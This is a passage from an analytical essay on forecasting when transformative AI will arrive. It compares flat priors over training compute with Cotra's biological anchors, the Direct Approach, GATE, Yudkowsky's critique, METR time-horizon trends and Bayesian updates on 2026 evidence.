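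Ord's argument and the argument from unreliable intuition have different implications when experts change their minds. Someone who mixes expert views has to update when the experts do. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A mixture that included their views would have shifted both times, while a flat prior over compute would have shifted only as developers trained larger models without achieving transformative AI. Following the experts is better if they were responding to evidence, and worse if their changes were noise.

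Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Ord notes that people use the same words for different thresholds, and that one person may stress the earliest plausible date while another stresses the most likely one. Combining their numbers without adjusting for these differences makes the distribution too wide. Forecasters also may not all be peers. In the benchmark contests, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself made the best-calibrated forecasts, and a forecaster who knew that would have had reason to give them more weight than the superforecasters.

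A mistake that the experts share is harder to correct, because a mixture of their forecasts will be too narrow. Weighting the two groups in the 2022 tournament equally would have given AI about a 5% chance of a gold-level olympiad result by July 2025. The groups disagreed, but both of their estimates were far too low. Ord's argument sets a minimum width for a forecast. A forecaster who suspects that the whole field leans one way needs some other reason to choose a wider one.

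## Compute estimates built on evidence, and how they fared

A forecaster who distrusts people's judgments of feasibility can use other evidence instead of a flat prior. Since 2020, researchers have tried to estimate the compute requirement from, for example, the computation in animal brains or the rate at which language models improve with scale. Their central estimates range from about 10^32 to 3 × 10^36 FLOP.

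### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked what a training run for transformative AI would most resemble, and considered six answers. Three of them take the size of the model from the human brain. Cotra supposed that the model would run at about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than evolution's. An ordinary neural network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training compute is then

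running speed × length of one training example × number of examples.

In existing models, the data needed grow roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, which gives about 10^13 examples for a model of this size. The length of an example was Cotra's biggest uncertainty. It depends on how long the model must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within a second, while a model that has to learn how to master new skills might need months of simulated experience for each example. With examples of 32 seconds, the product is

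10^16 × 32 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

Cotra multiplied whole distributions instead of single numbers and got a median of 10^31 FLOP. The estimate rose to 3 × 10^34 FLOP if each training example lasts about nine hours, and to 10^38 FLOP if each lasts about a year.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long examples but cuts the parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible brain. The other two anchors don't depend on the model's size. One multiplies the 10^24 FLOP of a human childhood by about a thousand, and the other uses evolution's 10^41 FLOP.

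| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short examples | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium examples | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long examples | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

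Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the least compute that would be enough for transformative AI. She used evidence to set some of the weights. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and around $1 million to train. If that much compute were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, so Cotra ruled out lower amounts and partly discounted amounts up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-example anchor's.

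She also found a test for the genome anchor. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if genome size determined the training cost, developers could have trained a mouse-sized model to learn new video games quickly for about $2.25 million. Several groups had tried to build models that learn new skills that quickly, and none had succeeded.

Most of the weighting was still judgement. Cotra wrote that it depends on intuitions that differ from person to person, and that someone could defend assigning 25% instead of 10% to requirements above evolution's.

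### How long a model can pass for a person

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that biological anchors have many free variables and make no predictions that anyone can check before human-level AI arrives. Their method, the Direct Approach, starts from a language model's error at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The amount D by which this error exceeds the lowest possible error is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell whether a person or the model wrote the text.

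Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops when 90% sure. The number of tokens needed is then about

k = 1.76 × s / D,

where s is how many times more slowly a human judge learns than an ideal one. The 1.76 comes from the odds of 9 to 1 at which the judge stops, since 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76.

DeepMind's 2022 scaling law gives D for any amount of training compute. For the company's Chinchilla model, trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, D is about 0.24. An ideal judge would need seven tokens to tell Chinchilla's text from human text, and a judge fifty times slower would need about 360. Because D is inversely proportional to the 0.15 power of compute, fooling the judge for ten times as many tokens takes about three million times the compute.

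The forecaster must then decide what length is enough. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch AI's staff. The central 70% range was about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length and 10 to 290 for the slowdown. The middle of both ranges gives the 10^35 FLOP mentioned earlier. Together, the ranges give a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude, so the method clarifies the question but doesn't narrow the answer much.

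The result is an upper bound because a system can be competent without passing for a person. A Go program can beat every human while playing moves that no human would choose. There is now some evidence that the bound is loose. By the formula above, a run of Grok 4's size with 2026 algorithms should fool a typical judge for only about 2,000 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 words. But Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in 2026 that models could handle tasks that take people hours and were close to handling a full day's work. Such tasks usually involve reading and writing far more than 2,000 tokens. Many of them also have answers that a computer can check, which makes them an easier test than most jobs.

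Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments that could reduce the uncertainty. To measure the slowdown, volunteers would read text one word at a time and say when they were 90% sure who wrote it. Researchers could also apply the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where they know how much compute it took to reach human level.

### Barnett's own estimate and GATE

Barnett also wrote the Epoch AI framework that centres the requirement on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. He got that figure by lowering the upper bound a few orders of magnitude, since the bound was meant to be too high for a central estimate. About half an order of magnitude of the reduction reflects a year of algorithmic progress, and the rest is his judgement. He also used judgement to cut the standard deviation from seven orders of magnitude to three.

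Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would change the world economy, has a default of 10^36.5 FLOP for the effective compute needed for full automation. Users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. These numbers come from Cotra's report, which used 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* measures effective compute relative to the start of 2025. Algorithms improved roughly threefold a year in between, so if the numbers weren't adjusted, they overstate the requirement by about two orders of magnitude.

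In the model, developers can also substitute runtime compute for training compute. By default, a hundredfold increase in runtime compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The substitution stops at a hundred-thousandfold increase, so it can reduce training compute by at most 2.5 orders of magnitude.

### The estimates beside the flat prior

These estimates assume algorithms from different years, so they must be converted to be compared. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of Grok 4's size with late-2026 algorithms is equivalent to 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, 4 × 10^28 with 2022 algorithms, 1.4 × 10^28 with 2023 algorithms and 4.5 × 10^27 with early-2025 algorithms. The table shows how far each estimate is from the figure for the same year's algorithms. In the fifth column, 10^35 FLOP always assumes 2020 algorithms.

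| Estimate | Algorithm year | Already crossed | Next three orders | Beyond 10^35 FLOP | Next three orders, given failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform prior, 10^21 to 10^41 | 2020 | 34% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| Cotra's anchors | 2020 | 14% | 18% | 52% | 20% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's upper bound | 2022 | 18% | 13% | 56% | 16% |
| Barnett's own estimate | 2023 | 10% | 29% | 30% | 32% |
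| *GATE*'s range, spread evenly | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

Cotra published her combined distribution as a graph, so her row is an approximation. It treats each anchor as a bell curve with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, which roughly reproduces the 30% and 10% that her update removed. It also puts 48% of the probability below 10^35 FLOP, close to her best guess of 50%.

Cotra's anchors and the flat prior differ by two percentage points in the probability they give to the next three orders of magnitude of compute, which developers would cross in about three years at the recent pace. Cotra's six hypotheses, and the neuroscience behind them, moved probability from the low end of the range to the middle but barely changed this near-term forecast. Only Barnett's own estimate gives a much higher chance, because Barnett used judgement to lower and narrow it.

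The zeros for *GATE* mean less than they seem to because its requirement is for automating every task. The model automates easier tasks with far less compute, so the economy could change enormously before developers reached 10^33 FLOP. If its numbers refer to 2020 algorithms, the chance of a requirement beyond 10^35 FLOP drops from 99% to 75%.

### An unknown key and an unknown lock

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, argued that we can learn almost nothing from calculations like Cotra's. He made the case in an imaginary dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI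 did not follow.

In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and an error in either of the others was enough to ruin his forecast.

Yudkowsky's main example is energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We know how brains and chips use energy, so we can see that the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky thinks comparing FLOP looks better only because we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will. If we learned the details, he argues, we would probably find that they use computation just as differently.

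He thinks Cotra's wide ranges don't answer this, because analysing an irrelevant quantity from several angles doesn't make it relevant. He recommended throwing out the whole model so that it couldn't influence anyone's thinking.

### The replies

In Cotra's report, an anchor counts as right if any training run with about that much compute would produce transformative AI, even if the run looks nothing like the one she sketched. Her defenders add that the estimates are better read as upper bounds. If a known route to transformative AI becomes affordable in some year, then by that year somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. So an estimate can be informative even if the first transformative system uses methods nobody has thought of.

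Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew whether the known route would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. That guess now looks wrong, because developers still train large neural networks in the same basic way, with reinforcement learning added, and their models are far more capable than GPT-4.

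Yudkowsky agreed that another possible objection had some justice, namely that he seemed to call the estimate both useless and predictably too high. He replied that the biological method gives little information about when AGI will arrive, and that, separately, his own view of AI suggested an earlier date than Cotra's.

A commenter on the essay argued that a forecast should use compute, labour and time, but that compute deserves the most attention because it has grown far more than labour. This is a good reason to forecast with compute, but it doesn't establish how much compute will be enough.

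### A flatter distribution, or none

Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who makes plans behaves as if some futures were likelier than others, so he doesn't conclude that forecasters should do without probabilities. He advises them to admit that these probabilities are intuitive and not to centre them on a biological number.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think that doubt should push everyone towards the most spread-out distribution available. One of his characters argues that it should, and that this means later dates for AGI. Yudkowsky replies with an ignorance prior over the time a species takes to build AGI. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building it, so the prior gives a median wait of about another 50,000 years. By Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the next thousand years is then only 2%. This distribution is very spread out, but it is not modest to be 98% sure that AGI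 won't arrive in the next thousand years.

Applied to compute, his objection removes the reason for concentrating probability around Cotra's middle anchors, which flattens the distribution. But the flat prior's upper bound also comes from biology. Without that bound the prior is not a probability distribution, so a forecaster who fully accepts the objection has no distribution over compute.

The objection's force depends on whether evolution's figure is comparable to the 20 watts. The brain shows that 20 watts can power a mind, but engineers have no idea how to build a machine that thinks on so little. They do know roughly how to imitate evolution, by generating many variants, keeping the best ones and repeating. An argument that this would work with 10^41 FLOP doesn't require the first AGI to use computation as brains do. Despite the earlier doubts about luck and the simulated environment,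 that argument supports a rough ceiling, with some probability reserved for needing more. The objection is strong against Cotra's medians but much weaker against this ceiling, so it is a better argument for a flatter distribution than for having none.

### Why the median near 2050 looks late

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander judged that the median was about twenty years too late, because most forecasts he considered serious by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He was comparing it with other forecasts, not with an outcome. The median expert on the 2026 panel still forecast 2050, though for AGI rather than transformative AI.

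The error in one input, algorithmic progress, is much clearer. Cotra was roughly right about how fast spending and the price of computation would change, but she expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

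The 30% came mainly from the OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, because researchers had worked directly on that benchmark and couldn't do the same for transformative AI. Even without her adjustment, the forecast would have been less than half of the measured pace on a logarithmic scale. Astral Codex Ten explains that later research found efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple gains, than at the frontier.

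Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, and the blogger nostalgebraist criticised her for this. Yudkowsky pointed out that her rate of progress implied only a fiftyfold gain since 2006, which would mean that researchers with 2006 methods and fifty times the compute could have matched the AI of 2021. He had no better estimate, but he had identified algorithmic progress as the model's weak input.

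We can keep Cotra's anchors and weights unchanged and start from GPT-3's compute in 2020. The chance that developers have enough compute for transformative AI by 2030 is then about 12% if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 40% if it grows 10.7-fold.

### Whether the requirement mattered less

Alexander concluded that the choice of anchors made little difference, because the high and low anchors cancel out and keeping only the middle one barely moves the median. He also thought the middle anchor, with examples lasting hours or days, was about right, but he based this on an intuition about how far AI still had to go.

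The anchors also matter more than you would guess from the median. The next table shows when effective compute would reach each of the three brain-sized anchors, starting from GPT-3 and assuming steady growth.

| Requirement, 2020 algorithms | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 2034 | 2027 |
| 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2040 | 2031 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2046 | 2034 |

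Correcting the growth rate moves the middle date by nine years. At the corrected rate, switching from the lowest of these anchors to the highest moves it by seven. The anchors' effects cancelled out in Cotra's forecast because she put weight on anchors both above and below the middle. A forecaster who picked only one anchor could have been wrong by several years in either direction.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on another doubt from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how much worse machine learning was than the brain by comparing human technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She settled on about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons are unrelated to the algorithms of 2020, and that someone making them twenty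 years earlier or later would have reached nearly the same number.

If so, the label "2020 algorithms" is partly arbitrary, and faster algorithmic progress makes this a bigger problem. Suppose the same reasoning in 2000 would also have given a requirement of 10^35 FLOP. By 2020, that requirement would have fallen by 2.3 orders of magnitude at 30% progress a year, or by 9.5 at 200%. A forecast that corrects Cotra's growth rate but keeps her starting figure therefore depends more on the date of that figure than hers did. The error could go either way, since the right date might be later than 2020. The 2020 date is not entirely arbitrary, because the trend in data and the ratio of computation to parameters came from the neural networks of the day.

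### Single values for uncertain inputs

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for using single values where it needed distributions. Cotra spread the compute requirement over more than twenty orders of magnitude but represented algorithmic progress as a narrow range of halving times. The forecast looked very uncertain but left out most of the uncertainty about one of its most important inputs.

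A forecaster in 2020 who gave equal weight to progress of 30%, 68% and 200% a year, and kept Cotra's other inputs, would have put the chance of having enough compute by 2030 at about 20% instead of 12%. The three rates give chances of 12%, 17% and 32% respectively. The average is higher because available compute was still well below the middle of the requirement curve, where gaining an order of magnitude adds more probability than losing one takes away.

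In this case, allowing for doubt about a single number would have nearly doubled the estimated chance of an early arrival, though many people treat doubt about a model as a reason to expect AI later. *GATE* has a similar weakness in its default form, which gives the compute requirement one value and has investors know it in advance. In an optional setting, investors are unsure of the requirement and revise their beliefs as AI develops.

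## When an ignorance prior is the right tool

A forecaster in late 2026 has the flat prior, several evidence-based estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, and a lot of information about what AI can already do. The flat prior uses almost none of that information. Davidson proposed two tests for whether a prior of this kind is worth using. It must apply to the question, and it must be useful given what else the forecaster knows.

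### Applicable and useful

A prior like Davidson's applies when the evidence it takes into account doesn't suggest a specific duration or a latest possible date, and when the forecaster is deeply uncertain how hard the task is. Research at the frontier of knowledge often meets both conditions, as do some political questions, such as when the United States will stop being the strongest power. The date of the next British election doesn't meet them, because the law sets a deadline. Neither does a project that closely resembles many earlier ones that all took about the same time.

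An ignorance prior can apply to a question and still be useless. For example, someone could build one for the release date of the next iPhone, but it would be pointless if Apple had already announced the date. Under Davidson's rule, an ignorance prior is not useful when it leaves out reliable and informative evidence.

An ignorance prior is less suitable when we can measure progress towards a goal, which is a common case. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a chip has risen at a fairly steady rate, so we can forecast when it will pass a threshold by extending the trend. An ignorance prior is also less suitable for an event with visible precursors, such as a large civilisation on Mars.

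The shape of the prior depends on whether the forecaster has a credible end-point, meaning an amount of effort by which success is very likely. If there is one, Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution, or possibly a log-normal one, which he didn't model. An even spread is arbitrary without a credible end-point, because the chance of success per step depends on where the forecaster ends the distribution, and it suddenly falls to zero there. For compute, the only serious candidate is the 10^41 FLOP estimate for evolution. A forecaster who gives that amount an 80% chance of being enough has a reason to use the log-uniform prior, while one who gives it 50% would do better with the long-tailed beta-geometric prior.

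### How the compute requirement scores

An ignorance prior still applies to the compute needed for transformative AI, because there is no accepted theory of how much is enough and estimates based on evidence still differ widely.

Usefulness is harder to judge, and the answer has changed since Davidson wrote in 2021. He listed things that AI systems were nowhere near doing as well as people, including running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. He thought these gaps should lower the probability of AGI within a few years below what his prior gave. AI systems now do a substantial part of the research at some AI companies, so scientific research no longer belongs on that list without qualification.

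The prior therefore omits much richer evidence than it once did. Whether that evidence is as informative as a transistor count depends on how well today's measurements track the distance to transformative AI.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a transistor count for AI. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the human time at which that chance falls to 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours.

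In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within two months METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test and few of them were very long.

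The trend is steep, but nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough for transformative AI. The table extrapolates from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 under three assumptions about the length needed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Cotra described the pace from 2019 to 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year, or roughly one every seven months.

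| Horizon that would be enough | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | 2029 | 2032 |

All six dates fall within five years of each other. If the time horizon were as good a guide as the transistor count, we would not need a flat prior over twenty orders of magnitude of compute.

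Errors in the measured horizons have a fairly small effect on the dates in the table. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR had systematically misjudged the human times, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by five to eight months.

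The units are a bigger problem, because a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend line that includes this easier range may overstate how fast AI improves on longer tasks. But the easier range can't explain the recent pace, because the horizon kept growing quickly after models had passed it.

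The tasks may also be unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that all of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since success on checkable software tasks is surely some evidence about other work, but these objections are good reasons not to read the table as a forecast.

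### AI on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish data on their own work, which avoids some of Witkin's objections. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

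These numbers are well below the benchmark results. By October, OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon on real work was probably around three hours. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so if it stayed the same, it would delay the dates in the table by 8 to 14 months.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. The October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents' ability to sometimes complete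 long tasks may be improving faster than their reliability, and many jobs require reliability.

METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI speeds up research about 1.8 times, which Davidson's takeoff model predicts when AI does 40% of the tasks. Davidson put only four orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI, so AGI would be less than four orders of magnitude away if the rest of the economy were as easy to automate as AI research. The rest of the economy is probably harder to automate, because much of AI research consists of code and experiments whose results a computer can check.

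The speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. These reports came partly from informal polls. A twelvefold productivity gain that only doubles the rate of progress suggests that the staff overestimate the gain, or that the parts of the work AI speeds up most don't limit progress.

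### Mathematics and judgement

AI has made its most impressive advances in research mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude produced with Levent Alpöge in November 2026 was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. If the compute needed for transformative AI were tens of thousands of times larger than the largest training run, few people would have expected AI to settle a problem like this so soon.

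Computers can check mathematical proofs and much code, so developers can train a model on these tasks by rewarding it whenever it succeeds. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. METR's update of 20 November 2026 included longer and more open-ended tasks to test this difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

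The models did badly on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that these failures didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America. Someone who thinks transformative AI has to choose research directions or run organisations could reasonably count these results as evidence that it isn't close.

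### Updating the flat prior

We can update the flat prior on all of this evidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose developers have crossed six orders of magnitude above 10^21 FLOP without building transformative AI, which is about right if the largest 2026 run used 10^27. This removes 24 of the original 100 points of probability and leaves 76. The next three orders hold 12 of them, so the chance that three more orders are enough is 12/76, or 16%.

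Now suppose that the abilities of today's AI are four times as likely if the requirement lies within those three orders as they are if it lies further away. The 12 points count four times, and the other 64 count once:

(4 × 12) / (4 × 12 + 64) = 48/112 ≈ 43%.

The abilities that models lack are evidence in the other direction. If models would be three times as likely to lack judgement when the requirement is far away as when it is near, that evidence alone lowers the 16% to 6%. The table combines both pieces of evidence.

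| Evidence included | Likelihood ratio for "within three orders" | Chance that three more orders are enough |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the failure so far | 1 | 16% |
| Lack of judgement only | 1/3 | 6% |
| Strong results on checkable tasks only | 4 | 43% |
| Both | 4/3 | 20% |
| Task length, research speed-up and mathematics, each counted separately at 4 | 64 | 92% |

The last row is a mistake because it multiplies the three results' ratios as if the results were independent. All three came about because developers have become good at training models on checkable tasks, so once we have seen one, the other two are much less surprising. The fact that AI hasn't yet transformed the world shouldn't be counted as further evidence either, because it has already removed the first 24 points.

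These ratios are judgements. A forecaster can estimate one by supposing that the requirement is 10^38 FLOP and asking how surprising AI's 2026 abilities would then be. They would be somewhat surprising, but not astonishing, because a system could be superb at checkable tasks and still lack something that takes vastly more compute. A combined ratio between about 1.5 and 4 seems defensible, which gives a chance between 22% and 43%.

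A sharp boundary at three orders of magnitude is also artificial. The evidence could instead be four times as likely for a requirement in the next three orders as for one beyond the next six, and twice as likely for one in the three between. The chance that the requirement falls in the first three orders would then drop from 43% to 39%, and the chance that it falls in the first six would rise from 54% to 58%.

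The starting point hardly affects these results. Developers have crossed about 8.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so the chance that the next three are enough for transformative AI starts at 18%, and multiplying the odds by 4 raises it to 47%. At the recent pace, developers would cross those three orders in about three years, while three orders of physical compute would take more than five years.

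### When the evidence is another year without success

Davidson's estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% when he adds five more years of failure, which shows how a prior moves when that is the only new evidence. The two figures imply that he originally gave about 3.6% to the five years from 2021 to 2025 and about 4.4% to the next eleven. The estimate fell mainly because the probability assigned to the first five years no longer counted.

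Davidson introduced this calculation as a way to use evidence about current systems. If someone in 2021 could see that AGI was at least five years away, they could immediately condition on failure until 2025 and get 4.6%. Someone who could rule out AGI for longer could condition on failure until a later year.

Evidence of AI capabilities would now raise Davidson's figure. If today's abilities were four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, 4.6% would become 16%, twice his original estimate. The prior and the new evidence matter about equally here. The 16% is still far below what the same ratio gives with the flat prior over compute, mostly because his 4.6% depends on years of research and on projections of compute growth that turned out too low.

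### The range of current forecasts

Forecasters who use all this evidence still disagree, though less than they did. *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2023) gave median waits of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The longest was Ege Erdil's, which put the date at about 2063. By early 2025 his median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In a November 2026 debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion.

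Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. His median for AI that learns on the job like a human had been 2032. These milestones differ, so the ten years between 2030 and 2040 only roughly measure the disagreement. But both forecasts have moved earlier as the evidence came in, and neither is close to the flat prior's range of outcomes, which leaves a quarter of the probability on requirements above 10^41 FLOP.

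The forecasters would probably use different numbers in the same calculation. The flat prior gives a forecast like Patel's only with a likelihood ratio well above 4 or faster growth in compute. Erdil's forecast is closer to what a modest ratio gives.

### Whether compute is what's missing

A prior over compute assumes that enough compute, perhaps with better algorithms, would produce transformative AI. Tsvi doubts this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, arguing that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through a very rich search, and that people have found only a few. On this view, the performance of current systems is weak evidence that they are close to being strong minds, because they copy ideas from human data, whereas a child works out most of its concepts for itself.

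Tsvi's opponent in that exchange, Abram, replied that developers have already changed their methods twice, from imitating text to training on human feedback and then to training on checkable answers. Each change raised the limit on what a model could learn. Abram also cited the BabyLM competition, in which models learned language about as well as GPT-2 from roughly the amount of text a person encounters. And if one approach to building AI fails, researchers can try another, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence first. Both had agreed that models did badly on truly novel problems, and Abram's example was that a model asked to prove a new theorem usually made a basic logical error. The 2026 proofs have made that example out of date, but they don't refute Tsvi's wider claim about ideas.

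In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra answered that before seeing any results, someone could have given even odds to two hypotheses. One was that AI becomes more interesting as compute grows. The other was that it stays uninteresting at any amount of compute because a deep insight is missing. She thought the progress since then should move that person a long way towards the first.

The flat prior can represent Tsvi's position through the 20 percentage points it reserves for requirements above the range. Suppose today's abilities are as likely if a key idea is missing as if transformative AI is near, and a quarter as likely if the requirement lies elsewhere in the range. The reserve and the next three orders of magnitude then both get four times as much weight relative to the rest of the range. The chance that the requirement falls in the next three orders rises only to 28%, while the chance that no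 amount of compute in the range is enough rises from 26% to 47%. So the disagreement with Tsvi is over how surprising today's AI would be if key ideas were missing. After the events of 2026, it seems right to say it would be at least somewhat surprising.

### A threshold without a clear edge

Another objection is that transformative AI has no sharp boundary, so its arrival date isn't well defined. In the essay for Forethought, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see from the ground that they will be inside it and later above it, but as the mist thickens around them, they can't say exactly when they entered. Ord notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* already argued that current AI counts as AGI.

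The vague definition of transformative AI does little harm to a prior spread over many orders of magnitude of compute. If a stricter definition needs ten times as much compute, only two of the next three orders of magnitude count, and the 16% chance that those three are enough falls to 11%. If a looser definition needs a tenth as much, the chance rises to 21%. The vagueness matters more as developers approach the threshold, because the evidence then starts to depend on which abilities the definition requires. Ord suggests choosing a threshold that matters for decisions, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, that had made half of people permanently unemployable, or that had doubled the pace of technological progress.

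### Hiding behind a wide prior

A forecaster can also use a wide prior to avoid looking at the evidence. Someone who keeps the flat prior unchanged in late 2026 gives every piece of evidence a likelihood ratio of one. They are assuming, for example, that AI would have been just as likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis if transformative AI needed 10^40 FLOP as if it needed 10^28. This is a strong assumption, not a neutral one, and few people would want to defend it if they stated it explicitly.

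Davidson didn't intend his prior to be used this way. He wrote that the more confident someone is in arguments about how AI works, the less they should rely on his numbers. Forecasters can guard against misuse by saying in advance which results would change their mind, and by how much. If they can't name any, they aren't using the prior as a starting point. For example, a forecaster might say they would double the odds that the requirement is near if METR's staff found AI-designed evaluations as useful as human-designed ones.

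### Near-term probabilities that are too high

The opposite complaint is that an ignorance prior puts too much probability on the next few years, because it gives the next increase in compute some chance of producing transformative AI however poor current systems are. In 2020, Davidson's flat prior gave a 27% chance that the next six orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, although GPT-3 was clearly a long way from doing most jobs. Developers have since increased effective compute by about that much without producing transformative AI.

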